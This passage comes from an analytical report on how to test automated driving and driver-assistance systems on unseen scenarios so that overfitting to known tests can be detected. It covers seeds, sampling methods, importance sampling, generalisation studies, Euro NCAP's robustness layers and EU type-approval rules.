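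The tester also discards near-copies of known tests. A simple rule is to reject a draw if every parameter lies within 5 per cent of its range from the value in a known test. With five parameters, each known test excludes at most 1 in 100,000 of the possibilities, so a uniform draw will rarely be rejected. The check matters more when there are thousands of training scenarios clustered around a few common values. The rule can also be too lenient, because it counts a scenario as new if the pedestrian is 20 cm taller, even when the speed and distances are identical and the car has to do the same thing. A better rule compares only the parameters that affect how the car should respond. A tester who can't see the manufacturer's training data can compare a draw only with published tests.

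### Whether a competent driver could stop

If nobody could have passed a scenario, a car's failure in it is no evidence of overfitting. For the pedestrian behind the lead car, the tester can check this with a formula. A driver who reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.5 s and hard braking at 8 m/s².

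| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 4.3 m | 8.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 12.1 m | 19.0 m |

A reveal at 15 m is therefore a fair test of avoidance at 30 km/h but not at 50 km/h, because a car that reacts and brakes as assumed can stop in time only from about 43 km/h or less. At 50 km/h, it still hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. The tester could keep this case to measure how much speed the car loses before the impact, but shouldn't fail the car for the collision.

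The answer depends on the assumed driver and road. A reaction time of one second adds about 4 m to the stopping distance at 30 km/h and 7 m at 50 km/h. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 26 m to stop from 50 km/h even with the faster reaction. Steering could also avoid some collisions that braking can't, although in this class the lead car may occupy the only free lane.

With the ranges above, the braking check removes about 8 per cent of evenly drawn scenarios, all of them with higher speeds and short reveals. The remaining scenarios are no longer spread evenly over the ranges, so the tester should publish the check along with the ranges. The familiar scenarios have to pass the same check, or the generalisation gap will partly reflect a difference in difficulty. If the check is too cautious, every scenario will leave plenty of room and even a poor car will pass the test.

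Many scenarios are too complicated for a formula, so Gerstenecker and colleagues ran a rule-based planner through their routes instead. Another option is to build only scenarios that have a solution. The map generators in *Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026), a study of wheeled robots, guarantee a passable route. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of real traffic. Each simulated vehicle had to reach the place where the recorded road user was nine seconds later, a goal that had evidently been achievable at least once.

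### Locking the seed

A computer produces its random numbers from a starting number, the seed. The same seed and program give the same scenarios, so a tester can repeat a test exactly, or use different seeds for training and testing to keep the two separate. In an example from *Environments*, a documentation page for the MetaDrive driving simulator, seeds 1,000 to 1,999 produce the training scenarios and seeds 0 to 199 produce the test scenarios.

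The tester should fix the seed before the first run so that nobody can keep drawing new ones until the results look good or bad. The seed must also stay secret until the test is over, since a developer who has both the seed and the generator can practise on the actual test. It can't be a small number, because a developer could train on every small seed. Training on MetaDrive's seeds 0 to 199 is harmless in a tutorial but would ruin an approval test. A tester can use a long random seed, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it beforehand and reveal the seed afterwards, so that the manufacturer can confirm that nobody changed it. The tester also has to keep a copy of the program, because an update may turn the same seed into different scenarios. The next test needs a new seed because the old scenarios are no longer unseen.

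### Grids, draws and searches

A thousand random draws include about a thousand different speeds, and they are enough to estimate a pass rate of 90 per cent to within about two percentage points, however many parameters there are. If a tester instead tried every combination on a grid, five parameters with ten values each would require 100,000 runs. At a minute per run, that takes 69 days of continuous driving, and a sixth parameter extends it to almost two years. The grid would still include only ten speeds, so it could miss a fault that occurs between two of them.

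| Method | How the tester picks scenarios | What the pass rate estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Every value in a range is equally likely | Average over the stated ranges | Ignores how common each case is on the road |
| Sampling from recorded traffic | Values occur as often as in the recordings | Average over that traffic | Dangerous cases are rare |
| Covering design | Every pair of parameter values occurs at least once | No defined average | Can miss faults that need three values together |
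| Failure search | Earlier results guide the choice towards failures | No defined average | Results depend on how hard the tester searched |

The pass rate on random scenarios depends on how testers sample them. Suppose a car always stops for a pedestrian at speeds up to 40 km/h and never at higher speeds. If testers draw speeds uniformly between 20 and 50 km/h, the car passes two thirds of the tests. If they draw speeds from real traffic, and only a tenth of drivers there approach faster than 40 km/h, it passes 90 per cent. Both figures are correct, so readers can't interpret a pass rate without knowing the sampling rule.

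A covering design needs far fewer tests than a full grid. For five parameters with ten values each, a full grid takes 100,000 tests, but about 120 can include every pair of values, such as a short reveal with a small pedestrian. This is a good way to look for faults that depend on two conditions at once. However, the pass rate doesn't estimate performance across the parameter ranges or on the road, because the combinations are chosen for coverage.

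A failure search runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a collision, and adjusts the next scenario to make a collision more likely. Developers need such searches because a thousand random draws will usually miss a fault that affects one scenario in a million. But a search can find failures that reveal little about the car. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) warns that surrounding vehicles may learn to rush straight at the test car to cause a crash. A solvability check would remove many of these cases. *SPHINX* (2026) adds that a search may exploit loopholes in the simulator, and that two scenarios with the same score can expose different weaknesses, so a bad score doesn't explain why the car failed.

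A search also cannot measure a generalisation gap. If it finds 50 collisions in novel scenarios and the car had none in familiar ones, the car may have overfitted, or it may fail equally rarely in both and the tester searched only the novel ones. Searching both with equal effort would be fairer, but the number of failures would still depend on how easily the search method found them. Testers can make better use of the results by defining a new scenario class around a failure and drawing fresh scenarios from it at random. The pass rate then estimates how often the car passes in that class, but only in that class, which the tester chose because the car had failed there.

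### Counting rare crashes

Sampling from recorded traffic gives the average that matters most to the public, but a car that drives reasonably well rarely crashes. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, used a form of importance sampling to make crashes more frequent in a simulation and still estimate how often they would occur in normal traffic. The tester draws dangerous events more often than they really occur, then corrects the estimate for the difference.

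Their tests each cover 400 metres of motorway. In the ordinary version, every surrounding vehicle chooses one of 33 manoeuvres each second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. The probabilities come from recordings of drivers in Michigan. In the accelerated version, the program also calculates for each nearby vehicle

criticality = probability of the manoeuvre in traffic × probability that it leads to a crash with the test car

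and adds up the results for all the manoeuvres open to that vehicle. If any vehicle has a total above a threshold, the one with the highest total becomes the challenger for that second. It then draws its manoeuvre from a new distribution

q = ε × P + (1 − ε) × C

where P is the distribution in normal traffic, C is the criticality scaled so that it adds up to 1, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The other vehicles continue to drive normally. Feng and colleagues changed fewer than 2 per cent of the manoeuvres near the test car.

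The raw crash rate is now far too high, so each crash counts only in proportion to how likely the same events would have been in normal traffic:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum of the weights of all tests that end in a crash

weight of a test = product of P/q over the altered manoeuvres

Suppose a certain cut-in happens once in 10,000 tests in normal traffic, and the tester makes it happen once in ten tests. Each crash it causes has a weight of 0.001, the ratio of the two frequencies. If 1,000 tests contain 100 such cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one crash in 50,000 tests. Ordinary sampling would give the same answer on average, since one test in 10,000 would have the cut-in and a fifth of those would end in a crash.

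Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars. One crashed in 4.6 per cent of the accelerated tests, but after the correction its weighted crash rate was about 1.6 in ten million. Estimating the rate to the target precision, within 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, took 23,200 tests instead of 141 million for this car and 87,400 instead of 43.9 million for the other. These are speed-ups of about 6,000 and 500 times, but the exact factors are uncertain. When the team repeated the accelerated tests ten times with three values of ε, the average numbers of tests implied speed-ups of about 15,000 to 62,000 times for the first car and 240 to 385 times for the second.

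The estimate is unbiased because ε keeps every manoeuvre in the traffic model possible. The program predicts the chance of a crash from a simple model of the test car, but a bad prediction mainly makes the test slower. The speed-up depends on changing only one vehicle at a time, because the weights are products, and altering every vehicle at every moment would make a few of them enormous and the estimate erratic. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes this as applying importance sampling to the critical variables only. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also adapts the distribution to the vehicle under test.

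Measuring a generalisation gap requires two scores, and a crash rate, however precise, is only one. A car that had overfitted to Michigan motorways might score very well in this simulation. To detect the overfitting, a tester would have to run the same car in traffic modelled on another region and compare the weighted crash rates. The simulation also covers only vehicles on dry motorways in daylight, and it does not test perception.

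### Roads assembled from blocks

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) ran the classic experiment with randomly generated roads in *MetaDrive*. Their simulator assembles road maps from seven types of block: straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-junctions and crossroads. It picks a block type at random, draws values such as curvature and length, and joins the block to an open end of the existing road. If the new block would overlap another, the simulator discards it and tries again. After too many failed attempts, it also removes the previous block. It then scatters traffic over the finished map.

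*Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020) had already reported the main experiment on PGDrive, the simulator's forerunner. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train driving agents on seven sets of maps, ranging from one map to 1,000, and tested them all on the same unseen maps. They used two learning algorithms and repeated every run five times. Agents trained on one map did far better on it than on unseen maps. As the number of training maps grew, success on unseen maps rose until it could match success in training. Li and colleagues found the same in MetaDrive, where crashes and departures from the road also fell sharply. Both papers plot the success rates as curves and don't give the exact size of the gap between training and unseen maps.

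The PGDrive study also tested overfitting to traffic density and to road layout separately. One agent trained at a fixed density of 0.1 vehicles per lane for every ten metres, and another at random densities between 0 and 0.4. The second drove better even at densities of 0.5 and 0.6, which neither had encountered in training. In another comparison, one agent trained on 300 single-block maps and another on 100 three-block maps. Both mastered their training maps, but the agent trained on single blocks did worse on unseen maps that combined three.

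Li and colleagues tested the agents on 100 traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, and found that adding generated training maps did not improve their performance. They then kept the training set at 100 scenes and replaced generated ones with other Waymo scenes. The agents did better in the Waymo test as the share of real scenes increased. An agent can perform as well on a generator's unseen maps as on its training maps and still do much worse elsewhere.

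Agents that trained on more than 100 Waymo scenes did slightly better in the test than in training. Li and colleagues suggest this was because people had carefully selected the test scenes, while the training scenes still included faulty recordings. A better test result like this doesn't mean that a system drives better in unfamiliar places.

### More varied training since 2025

Varied training can almost eliminate the gap in performance between training scenarios and new ones of the same kind, as later driving systems confirm. Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated road users on traffic scenes from Waymo, using a copy of the same small network to control each vehicle. On average, 99.84 per cent of the vehicles reached their goal in the training scenes and 99.81 per cent in 10,000 unseen ones. The collision rate rose only from 0.38 to 0.44 per cent. The vehicles were less reliable in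 scenes unlike the training data, but a few minutes of further training on those scenes brought them close to perfect.

In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) built a route generator for CARLA. CARLA's standard training routes contain some scenarios six times and others forty. The generator first searches all of CARLA's maps for places that suit a scenario. A car door that opens into traffic, for example, needs a parking lane on the right and an oncoming lane on the left. The generator then plans a short route through that place, with random distances before and after the event. Finally, it sets up CARLA's ready-made scenario with random values for settings such as the gaps between cars.

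*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* says that its generator can make more than a million combinations of route and scenario, but its supplement says more than 100,000. Holtz and colleagues used 8,000, because recording the sensor data takes a lot of resources. Adding these to the standard routes raised the success rate of their camera-based model, BevAD, from 55.3 to 72.7 per cent on Bench2Drive. The extra routes brought more data, more variety and a better balance between scenarios together, so the result doesn't show how much variety alone contributed. They also describe no check for generated routes that nearly copy the 220 test routes, although the generator covers every CARLA town.

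Reducing the detail that the planner received from the perception system also helped. The team did this before adding the new routes, and an early version's success rate on the Bench2Drive routes rose from 36.4 to 57.4 per cent. Its average error against recorded driving hardly changed, falling from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. The team suspects that the planner had based its actions on memorised landmarks, since its attention was often on distant or hidden places that had nothing to do with the traffic. The evidence is a few example images, but memorisation would explain why the problem showed up only when the model had to drive.

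Even with both improvements, BevAD did worse on Fail2Drive's novel routes than on the familiar ones. The route generator changes places, distances and traffic but always uses CARLA's own scenarios, so none of its 8,000 routes would have prepared the model for hay bales across the whole road.

*TerraZero*, by Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (July 2026), took randomisation further. Its simulator uses only the map from a recording and fills it with random road users, including jaywalkers, crashed cars and roadworks. It also varies the vehicles' sizes and handling and the rewards for good driving. The planners learned without examples of human driving and worked in other cities and on other datasets without further training. One of them scored highest on both the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a test of rarer and more interactive situations. Wu and colleagues write that a single map yields an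 "effectively unbounded supply of training scenarios". That is true of concrete scenarios, but the rule-based road users come from only eight generators, which people had to design.

### Overfitting to the generator

A new seed produces a new scenario of a kind the generator can already make. If the generator's programmers never thought of a pedestrian lying in the road, no seed will produce one. A system can therefore pass thousands of unseen tests by learning patterns in the generator's scenarios.

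The clearest measurement comes from Jestel and colleagues, who trained robot controllers to reach a goal using a laser scanner. They wrote four map generators. One scatters obstacles over open ground, another builds mazes, a third connects random points with passages, and the last fits tiles together into layouts such as warehouses. Each controller trained on maps from one generator or from all four, with new maps every million steps so it couldn't just memorise a few. The table shows the percentage of successful runs on 1,000 unseen maps from each generator, averaged over three training runs.

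| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Passages | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

A tester with only the first generator would have found the first controller almost perfect on unseen maps, but it crashed in 96.7 per cent of runs in mazes. Mazes were the hardest maps for every controller except the one trained only on them. That controller succeeded in 75.1 per cent of its maze runs, so difficulty explains only part of the first controller's drop in performance.

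A controller trained on all four generators did about as well as the best specialist on every type of map, but this left no unseen type to test it on. A fifth generator, kept out of training, would have shown whether the controller had learned to navigate in general or only on those four types. The only hint comes from trials with a real robot, where the controller drove reliably through a cluttered arena but had trouble with a dead end in a maze-like one.

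*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) provides similar evidence from simulated cars. It compared driving agents trained against different generators of dangerous traffic. Each agent tended to do best against the generator it had trained against. Performance fell more on scenarios from other sources for agents trained against the two less varied generators.

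Generators that accept written descriptions make it easier to add unusual objects, but the scenarios can still be of familiar types. In *Gen-NCAP* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues use language and image models to create vehicles and their movements from text prompts and insert them into recorded streets. Their benchmark has 300 scenarios but only eight types, modelled on Euro NCAP's tests. Another 300 scenarios of the same types would add little novelty for a developer who has trained on all eight.

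New draws from the training generator measure only the first part of the gap, the loss from familiar to fresh scenarios. To measure the further loss from fresh to novel ones, a tester has to withhold an entire scenario class or generator, preferably one written by people who didn't work on the training scenarios. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of situation that those people thought of. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept the same limit for Fail2Drive, since no test can cover every rare situation a car may meet.

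## Varied crash-avoidance tests in car safety ratings

New scenarios cost more to produce on a test track than in a simulator, so Euro NCAP rates cars on a limited list of scenarios, which it publishes. The European Transport Safety Council notes in *Euro NCAP* (2026) that manufacturers don't have to take part. Those that take part have a fixed target to work towards.

In one test under the 2023 rules, an adult dummy crossed from the near side of the road at 5 km/h while the car approached at 10 to 60 km/h. If the car didn't brake, it would hit the dummy either a quarter or three quarters of the way across the car's front. Engineers knew all these values in advance, and they knew the track would be dry and almost empty, with no shapes in the background that resembled the dummy. These conditions make results comparable, but they would also let a car pass by braking for any upright shape that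 moves across an empty surface, which wouldn't work in a street.

### Three levels of variation

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has added variations of its known tests. The rules and the figures here come from version 1.1 of its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025). Version 1.2 (2026) followed in July.

Each scenario is now a grid of test conditions. For an adult pedestrian coming from the near side, six car speeds and five points of impact make 30 cells by day and another 30 at night. Some cells form the standard range, the most basic and controlled version of the test, and the rest form the extended range, which generally changes only the point of impact and the speeds. Robustness layers change something else, such as the pedestrian's starting position. The standard range earns up to 48 of the 60 points for avoiding frontal collisions, and the extended range and robustness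 layers earn up to 6 each.

| Robustness layer | What changes | Scenarios | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person takes over from the driving robots before the impact | All except head-on | Track test |
| Target speed | A crossing pedestrian walks 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower | Crossing, turning and head-on | Track test |
| Target acceleration | The vehicle ahead brakes harder or more gently | Braking vehicle ahead | Track test |
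| Starting position | A crossing pedestrian starts 25 per cent nearer | Crossing pedestrians and cyclists, turning, braking vehicle ahead | Track test |
| Heading | The target is at an angle of 20 degrees | Crossing pedestrians and cyclists, stationary vehicle ahead | Track test |
| Target type | A van replaces the car, or a scooter the bicycle | All | Field data |
| Appearance | Colour, shape or accessories | All | Field data |
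| Weather | Rain, fog, dirt or ice | All | Field data |
| Low sun | Glare | All | Field data |
| Darkness | Almost no light | Those without a standard night test | Field data; track test on request |
| Headlamp glare | A stationary vehicle shines its lights at the car | Standard night tests | Field data; track test on request |
| Clutter | Posts, bins or bystanders near the target | Most | Field data; track test on request |
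| Obstruction | Different objects hide the target | Hidden child and hidden cyclist | Field data; track test on request |

Field data comes from real driving, and the manufacturer collects and reports it under Euro NCAP's rules. It could be better than a track test, since real pedestrians vary far more than dummies do, but a manufacturer's own data is not an independent check. The arrangement is weakest at detecting overfitting, because the protocol has no track test for appearance. A dummy with a different shape or different clothes would expose a car that had overfitted to the standard dummy's appearance.

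ANCAP's *Protocol Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025) defines the same three levels for Australia and New Zealand for 2026 to 2028, so a manufacturer that prepares for the European grid also prepares for much of the Australasian one.

### From prediction to score

Before testing, the manufacturer predicts the result in every cell. Green means no collision, and yellow, orange, brown and red mean increasingly fast impacts. The manufacturer can base its predictions on simulations that follow Euro NCAP's rules or simply claim the results. Euro NCAP asks for evidence to support claimed results only in some high-speed cases.

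Euro NCAP then randomly draws three to five standard cells and two extended cells from each scenario. It spreads the draw across the predicted colours and leaves out red cells, which earn no points. It also draws one robustness layer from those in the table that have a track test and under which the manufacturer predicted the car would perform. The laboratory adds this layer to the standard cells.

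In the daytime test with an adult from the near side, for example, the standard range is worth 0.5 points. A green cell counts as 1 and a yellow one as 0.75. If the manufacturer predicts green for half of the standard cells and yellow for the other half, the predicted score is 0.875 × 0.5, or 0.44 after rounding.

Euro NCAP might draw cells at 60, 40 and 30 km/h, and the layer that moves the pedestrian's starting position. According to Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the dummy normally starts 4 metres from the middle of the car's path, and the layer cuts that distance by 25 per cent. A dummy moving at 5 km/h then reaches the middle of the path 0.7 seconds sooner, which leaves the car that much less time to react. A car at 60 km/h covers 12 metres in that time.

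| Car's speed | Prediction | With the nearer start | With the normal start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | Yellow | Hits at 34 km/h (red) | Hits at 9 km/h (yellow) | Layer failed, prediction confirmed |
| 40 km/h | Green | Not run | Stops in time | Prediction confirmed |
| 30 km/h | Green | Not run | Hits at 14 km/h | Prediction missed |

At 60 km/h, yellow allows an impact speed of up to 10 km/h, plus a tolerance of 2 km/h for differences between laboratories. The car fails the first run with the layer, so the laboratory repeats the cell without the layer and drops it from the other two. After the miss at 30 km/h, the manufacturer may pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.

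The tests have now confirmed two of the three predictions, so the car keeps 67 per cent of its 0.44 points, or 0.29. With only one confirmed, it would keep 33 per cent if the predictions came from accepted simulations and nothing if the manufacturer had claimed them without simulation. In the extended range, one wrong prediction out of two halves the score for simulated predictions and reduces it to zero for claimed ones.

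Ten layers share 0.125 points across the day and night versions of this scenario, so failing one layer loses 0.0125 points. The missed prediction at 30 km/h lost 0.15 points, twelve times as much. The loss grows if the same layer fails in a second pedestrian scenario, because Euro NCAP then counts it as failed in every pedestrian scenario. Even so, a manufacturer can gain many more points by getting the known cells right than by coping with a pedestrian who starts a metre nearer.

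The protocol is also inconsistent about what counts as failing this layer. In one passage, any colour except red is acceptable when the pedestrian starts nearer, but in another, the layer fails if the colour is worse than predicted. An impact at 34 km/h fails under both, but one at 15 km/h would fail only under the second.

### What the random draw can detect

Euro NCAP draws the cells at random from a list that the manufacturer has already seen, so the draw mainly guards against false predictions. If a manufacturer overstated a quarter of the cells in one scenario, three random draws would miss all of them about 42 per cent of the time. But Euro NCAP draws 87 standard and 54 extended cells over the whole protocol, so widespread exaggeration would almost certainly be detected.

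The draw offers much less protection against overfitting. Engineers can practise on all 30 daytime cells, and a car that performed well only in those cells would still confirm every prediction. The grid moves in steps of 10 km/h, and the ordinary tests never use 37 or 45 km/h, whereas a scenario generator can pick any speed within a range.

Driver input is the exception. In a crossing scenario, the robots hand control to a person four seconds before the expected impact. The driver is meant to hold a steady course and speed while looking away from the target, for instance at a phone. The car drifts slightly in a way nobody can plan exactly, so each run is a slightly new concrete scenario, though the dummy and the empty track stay the same. Euro NCAP compares the result with the nearest standard cell.

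The laboratory could also use the layers to measure a generalisation gap if it ran every selected cell with and without the layer. At present it repeats a cell only after a failure, so it has matched pairs only for failures. Manufacturers that use simulation must predict results with and without these layers, so Euro NCAP receives a full set of matched pairs from them, but only simulated ones.

### How the standard test differs from real crashes

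The case for adding variation rests partly on crash records. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues studied crashes in which a car drove straight ahead and a pedestrian crossed its path. These made up 52 to 69 per cent of car-to-pedestrian crashes in their German and Swedish data, depending on the source and weighting.

Of 140 crashes examined in detail, 124 had posts, fences, bins or similar objects at the scene, and in 67 something had blocked the view. The cases were not chosen at random, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere, but crash scenes are clearly seldom as empty as a test track. The standard test's walking speed of 5 km/h is also low. In 321 reconstructed German crashes with a pedestrian from the right, the average walking speed was about 7 km/h, which is closer to the layer with a pedestrian at 8 km/h.

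This shows that the standard test is unrepresentative, but not that cars do worse outside it. Petersson and colleagues cite two 2023 conference papers as evidence that performance falls in more realistic surroundings. Their project, VERDAS, tested three systems on the market in both the standard scenarios and the proposed variations. This is the right comparison, but the results are in a separate project report, not in the paper.

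### Twelve production cars outside the standard tests

More detailed track results come from 2023, before the new protocol. The reinsurer Swiss Re and its partners spent eight months testing twelve production cars and a prototype that relied on lidar alone. *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prototype did best in most scenarios. The lidar maker Luminar funded the study, which is a reason for caution about the prototype's lead but matters less for comparisons among the production cars. The paper states that Luminar had no part in the design, analysis or writing.

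The testers started each scenario at its lowest speed and added 10 km/h at a time until the car failed to brake. Swiss Re then used the results in its own model to estimate what share of real collisions of that type the car would prevent. The table shows how many production cars had an estimate above zero, based on European crash statistics. It pairs scenarios that were in Euro NCAP's 2023 braking tests with similar ones that were not.

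| Situation | In the 2023 tests | Not in the 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Child steps out by day | From behind an obstacle: 4 of 12 | From behind a group of people: 6 of 12 |
| Pedestrian crosses from the left as the car turns left | Adult: 3 of 12 | Child: 5 of 12 |
| Stationary car ahead | By day: 9 of 12 | At night: 6 of 12 |
| Object on the road | None | Pallets: 0 of 12; tyre: 0 of 12 |

In the first two rows, the cars did slightly better in the unpublished scenarios, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. All four cars scored on the child behind the obstacle did better when a group of people hid the child. The group may have made the test easier, because a car can already detect people at the edge of the road and prepare to brake.

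Darkness seems to have been a problem whether or not engineers could prepare for it. Three cars lost their whole score in the stationary-car scenario at night, possibly because Euro NCAP didn't test it in the dark. But Euro NCAP already tested the hidden-child scenario at night, and the number of cars with a score still fell from four by day to one in the dark. The number fell by the same amount in the hidden-adult scenario, which was not in the 2023 tests at all.

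Di Lillo and colleagues note that rating programmes don't test objects like the pallets and the tyre, and link this to the lack of any response to them. The link is plausible, and it would mean that published tests influence which functions manufacturers build. That isn't overfitting in the strict sense, since a high score for braking behind cars doesn't imply that a car will brake for a tyre. Manufacturers may also have chosen not to brake for objects that their sensors couldn't reliably tell from harmless ones. The prototype did respond to both, but the campaign didn't measure how often any car braked without reason.

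None of these counts is strong evidence. The testers ran each setting once and, after the first failure, counted all higher speeds as failures. In about 43 per cent of tests, the driver steered away to avoid damage, and the team calculated the impact speed instead of measuring it. The speeds were also higher than Euro NCAP's. The hidden-child test ran from 45 to 75 km/h, while Euro NCAP's ran from 10 to 60. A car that always stopped for the child at 40 km/h could therefore score zero.

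### Separating the causes of a drop

A car might stop for the standard dummy on an empty track but hit the same dummy beside a lamp post. Its sensors may not distinguish the dummy from the post, its engineers may have tuned the braking to the published test conditions, or its network may have learned to recognise the dummy only against an empty background. The collision alone can't show which explanation is correct, but three further comparisons could.

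To find out whether the car has learned the look of the dummy, testers should change only the dummy's appearance. They could use a second dummy with the same size, movement and radar reflection but a different face, build and clothes, and run both in the same standard cell. If the second dummy is just as visible but the car brakes later for it over many runs, the car probably depends on features of the standard dummy.

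To detect tuning to the grid, testers need to do the opposite, keeping the same dummy and changing the values. A car that stops at 40 and 50 km/h should also stop at 45, which is no harder than 50. Repeated failures at 45 would be strong evidence that engineers or training had fitted the system to the published speeds.

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian beside a lamp post, testers need the sensor recordings to tell whether the sensors or the software was at fault. If a separate detection program, trained on other data, finds the pedestrian in the recordings, the sensors captured enough information and the car's software is at fault. If it finds nothing, a sensor limit is more likely, although the second program could also have missed the pedestrian because of its own weaknesses.

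A car that brakes for everything would pass all of these tests. Euro NCAP partly addresses this risk. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in tests at 40 km/h or above, the manufacturer has to show that the system rarely brakes without reason in real traffic. Euro NCAP may check this with scenarios in which the car shouldn't brake.

### Fairness and the published variations

Fixed tests have an advantage in a rating that compares manufacturers. Euro NCAP allows the pedestrian dummy's speed to vary by only 0.2 km/h, and the car may exceed its target speed by no more than 1 km/h. Two laboratories should then get nearly the same result, and a manufacturer that disputes a score can repeat the run.

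Random layers make comparisons between cars less fair. One car may face a slower pedestrian while its competitor faces one who starts a metre nearer, and nobody has shown that the two are equally difficult. The effect on scores is limited because testers repeat a failed cell without the layer, and the layer itself counts for little. But this also means that a car can fail every layer it is tested with and still earn full marks in the standard range.

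Euro NCAP also publishes the variations. For the test in which an adult crosses from the near side, its July 2026 list has nine kinds of clutter, including a dark SUV, a standing pedestrian, a bin, two parked bicycles and three poles of different thickness. It gives the position of each to within half a metre or a metre. *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios* provides ready-made simulations of many of the protocol's tests, so anyone can practise at least part of the protocol on a computer.

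Euro NCAP included pedestrian scenarios from the VERDAS project in its 2026 protocol, according to *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, a summary from Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova. Employees of Volvo Cars and Toyota co-wrote the project's crash study, so those companies probably knew of the proposals early and had a head start. Their involvement also helps because they have crash data and engineering knowledge that a rating body lacks.

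Preparing cars for this list could still make them safer, because posts stood near the pedestrian in most of the crashes that Petersson and colleagues examined. But a car might handle the three listed poles and still fail with a tree. Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 2 (VERDAS 2)* describes further cyclist scenarios planned for the 2029 protocol, which will again widen the range of tests. Euro NCAP could also keep the published grid for the main score and add a few hidden objects or in-between speeds. The comparison would stay fair if every car in a testing period faced the same additions.

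## Unseen scenarios in the approval rules for automated vehicles

Manufacturers need type approval, but not a safety rating. In the EU, the main text for driverless vehicles is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, drive a fixed route between two points, or park themselves. The approval authority may use scenarios that the manufacturer has never run, but doesn't have to. The regulation's rules on scenarios, documents and tests don't mention overfitting.

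### Who chooses the tests

The regulation lists a minimum set of scenarios, which apply if they fall within the vehicle's ODD. They include a pedestrian crossing the lane, perhaps with a ball or a shopping bag nearby, a fallen bicycle in the way, and a fully blocked lane. In another, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a pedestrian standing in the road, which is close to the cyclist scenario that UTAC later put in its random family. The list is public, so manufacturers can know all of these scenario classes in advance.

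After the manufacturer declares the limits of its system, the authority "shall define different combinations of test parameters", such as the vehicle's speed, the type and position of the target and the curve of the lane. The authority can also ask for additional scenarios anywhere within the ODD. The authority or its technical service has to conduct or witness physical tests, because approval can't rest on simulation alone.

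The testing rules don't require the authority to announce its parameter combinations in advance or to keep them secret. They also don't limit how often a manufacturer may try again, so it could retrain the system after a failure and retake the test. The authority has to record the parameters so that the test can be repeated, but it would need new values to find out whether the improvement carries over to other combinations.

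### Pass marks for unannounced values

A surprise test is fair only if the manufacturer could have known what counts as a pass. For some scenario classes, the EU regulation solves this with a formula instead of a list of values. If another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

The time to collision is how long the vehicle and the other road user would take to collide if neither changed speed. The difference in their speeds, in metres per second, is v. The deceleration the vehicle can achieve is β, the delay before it starts to brake is ρ, and the time it needs to reach full braking is τ. For a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 s and τ at 0.3 s. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

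The regulation tabulates the results in steps of 10 km/h, but an authority can choose any speed. At a difference of 37 km/h, the limit is 1.11 seconds, or about 11.4 metres, so the vehicle has to avoid a collision if a cyclist swerves in 12 metres ahead, but not if the distance is 10 metres. Testing at an in-between speed like this could reveal a system tuned to Euro NCAP's grid.

Other requirements are less suited to surprise tests. When travelling at up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is faster and the vehicle can no longer avoid the collision, it may reduce the harm instead, but the regulation gives no figure for the reduction. If a pedestrian comes out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must cut the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The regulation also suggests Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance for demonstrating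 that these requirements are met, which directs authorities back to a public catalogue.

An entirely new scenario class is even harder to judge. The general rule requires the vehicle to avoid "reasonably foreseeable" collisions. The regulation lists animals among the objects for manufacturers to consider, but its table of suitable responses has no entry for them. An authority would be within its powers to send a dummy deer across the track, but if the vehicle hit it, the manufacturer could still argue about what a suitable response would have been.

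### From defining to agreeing

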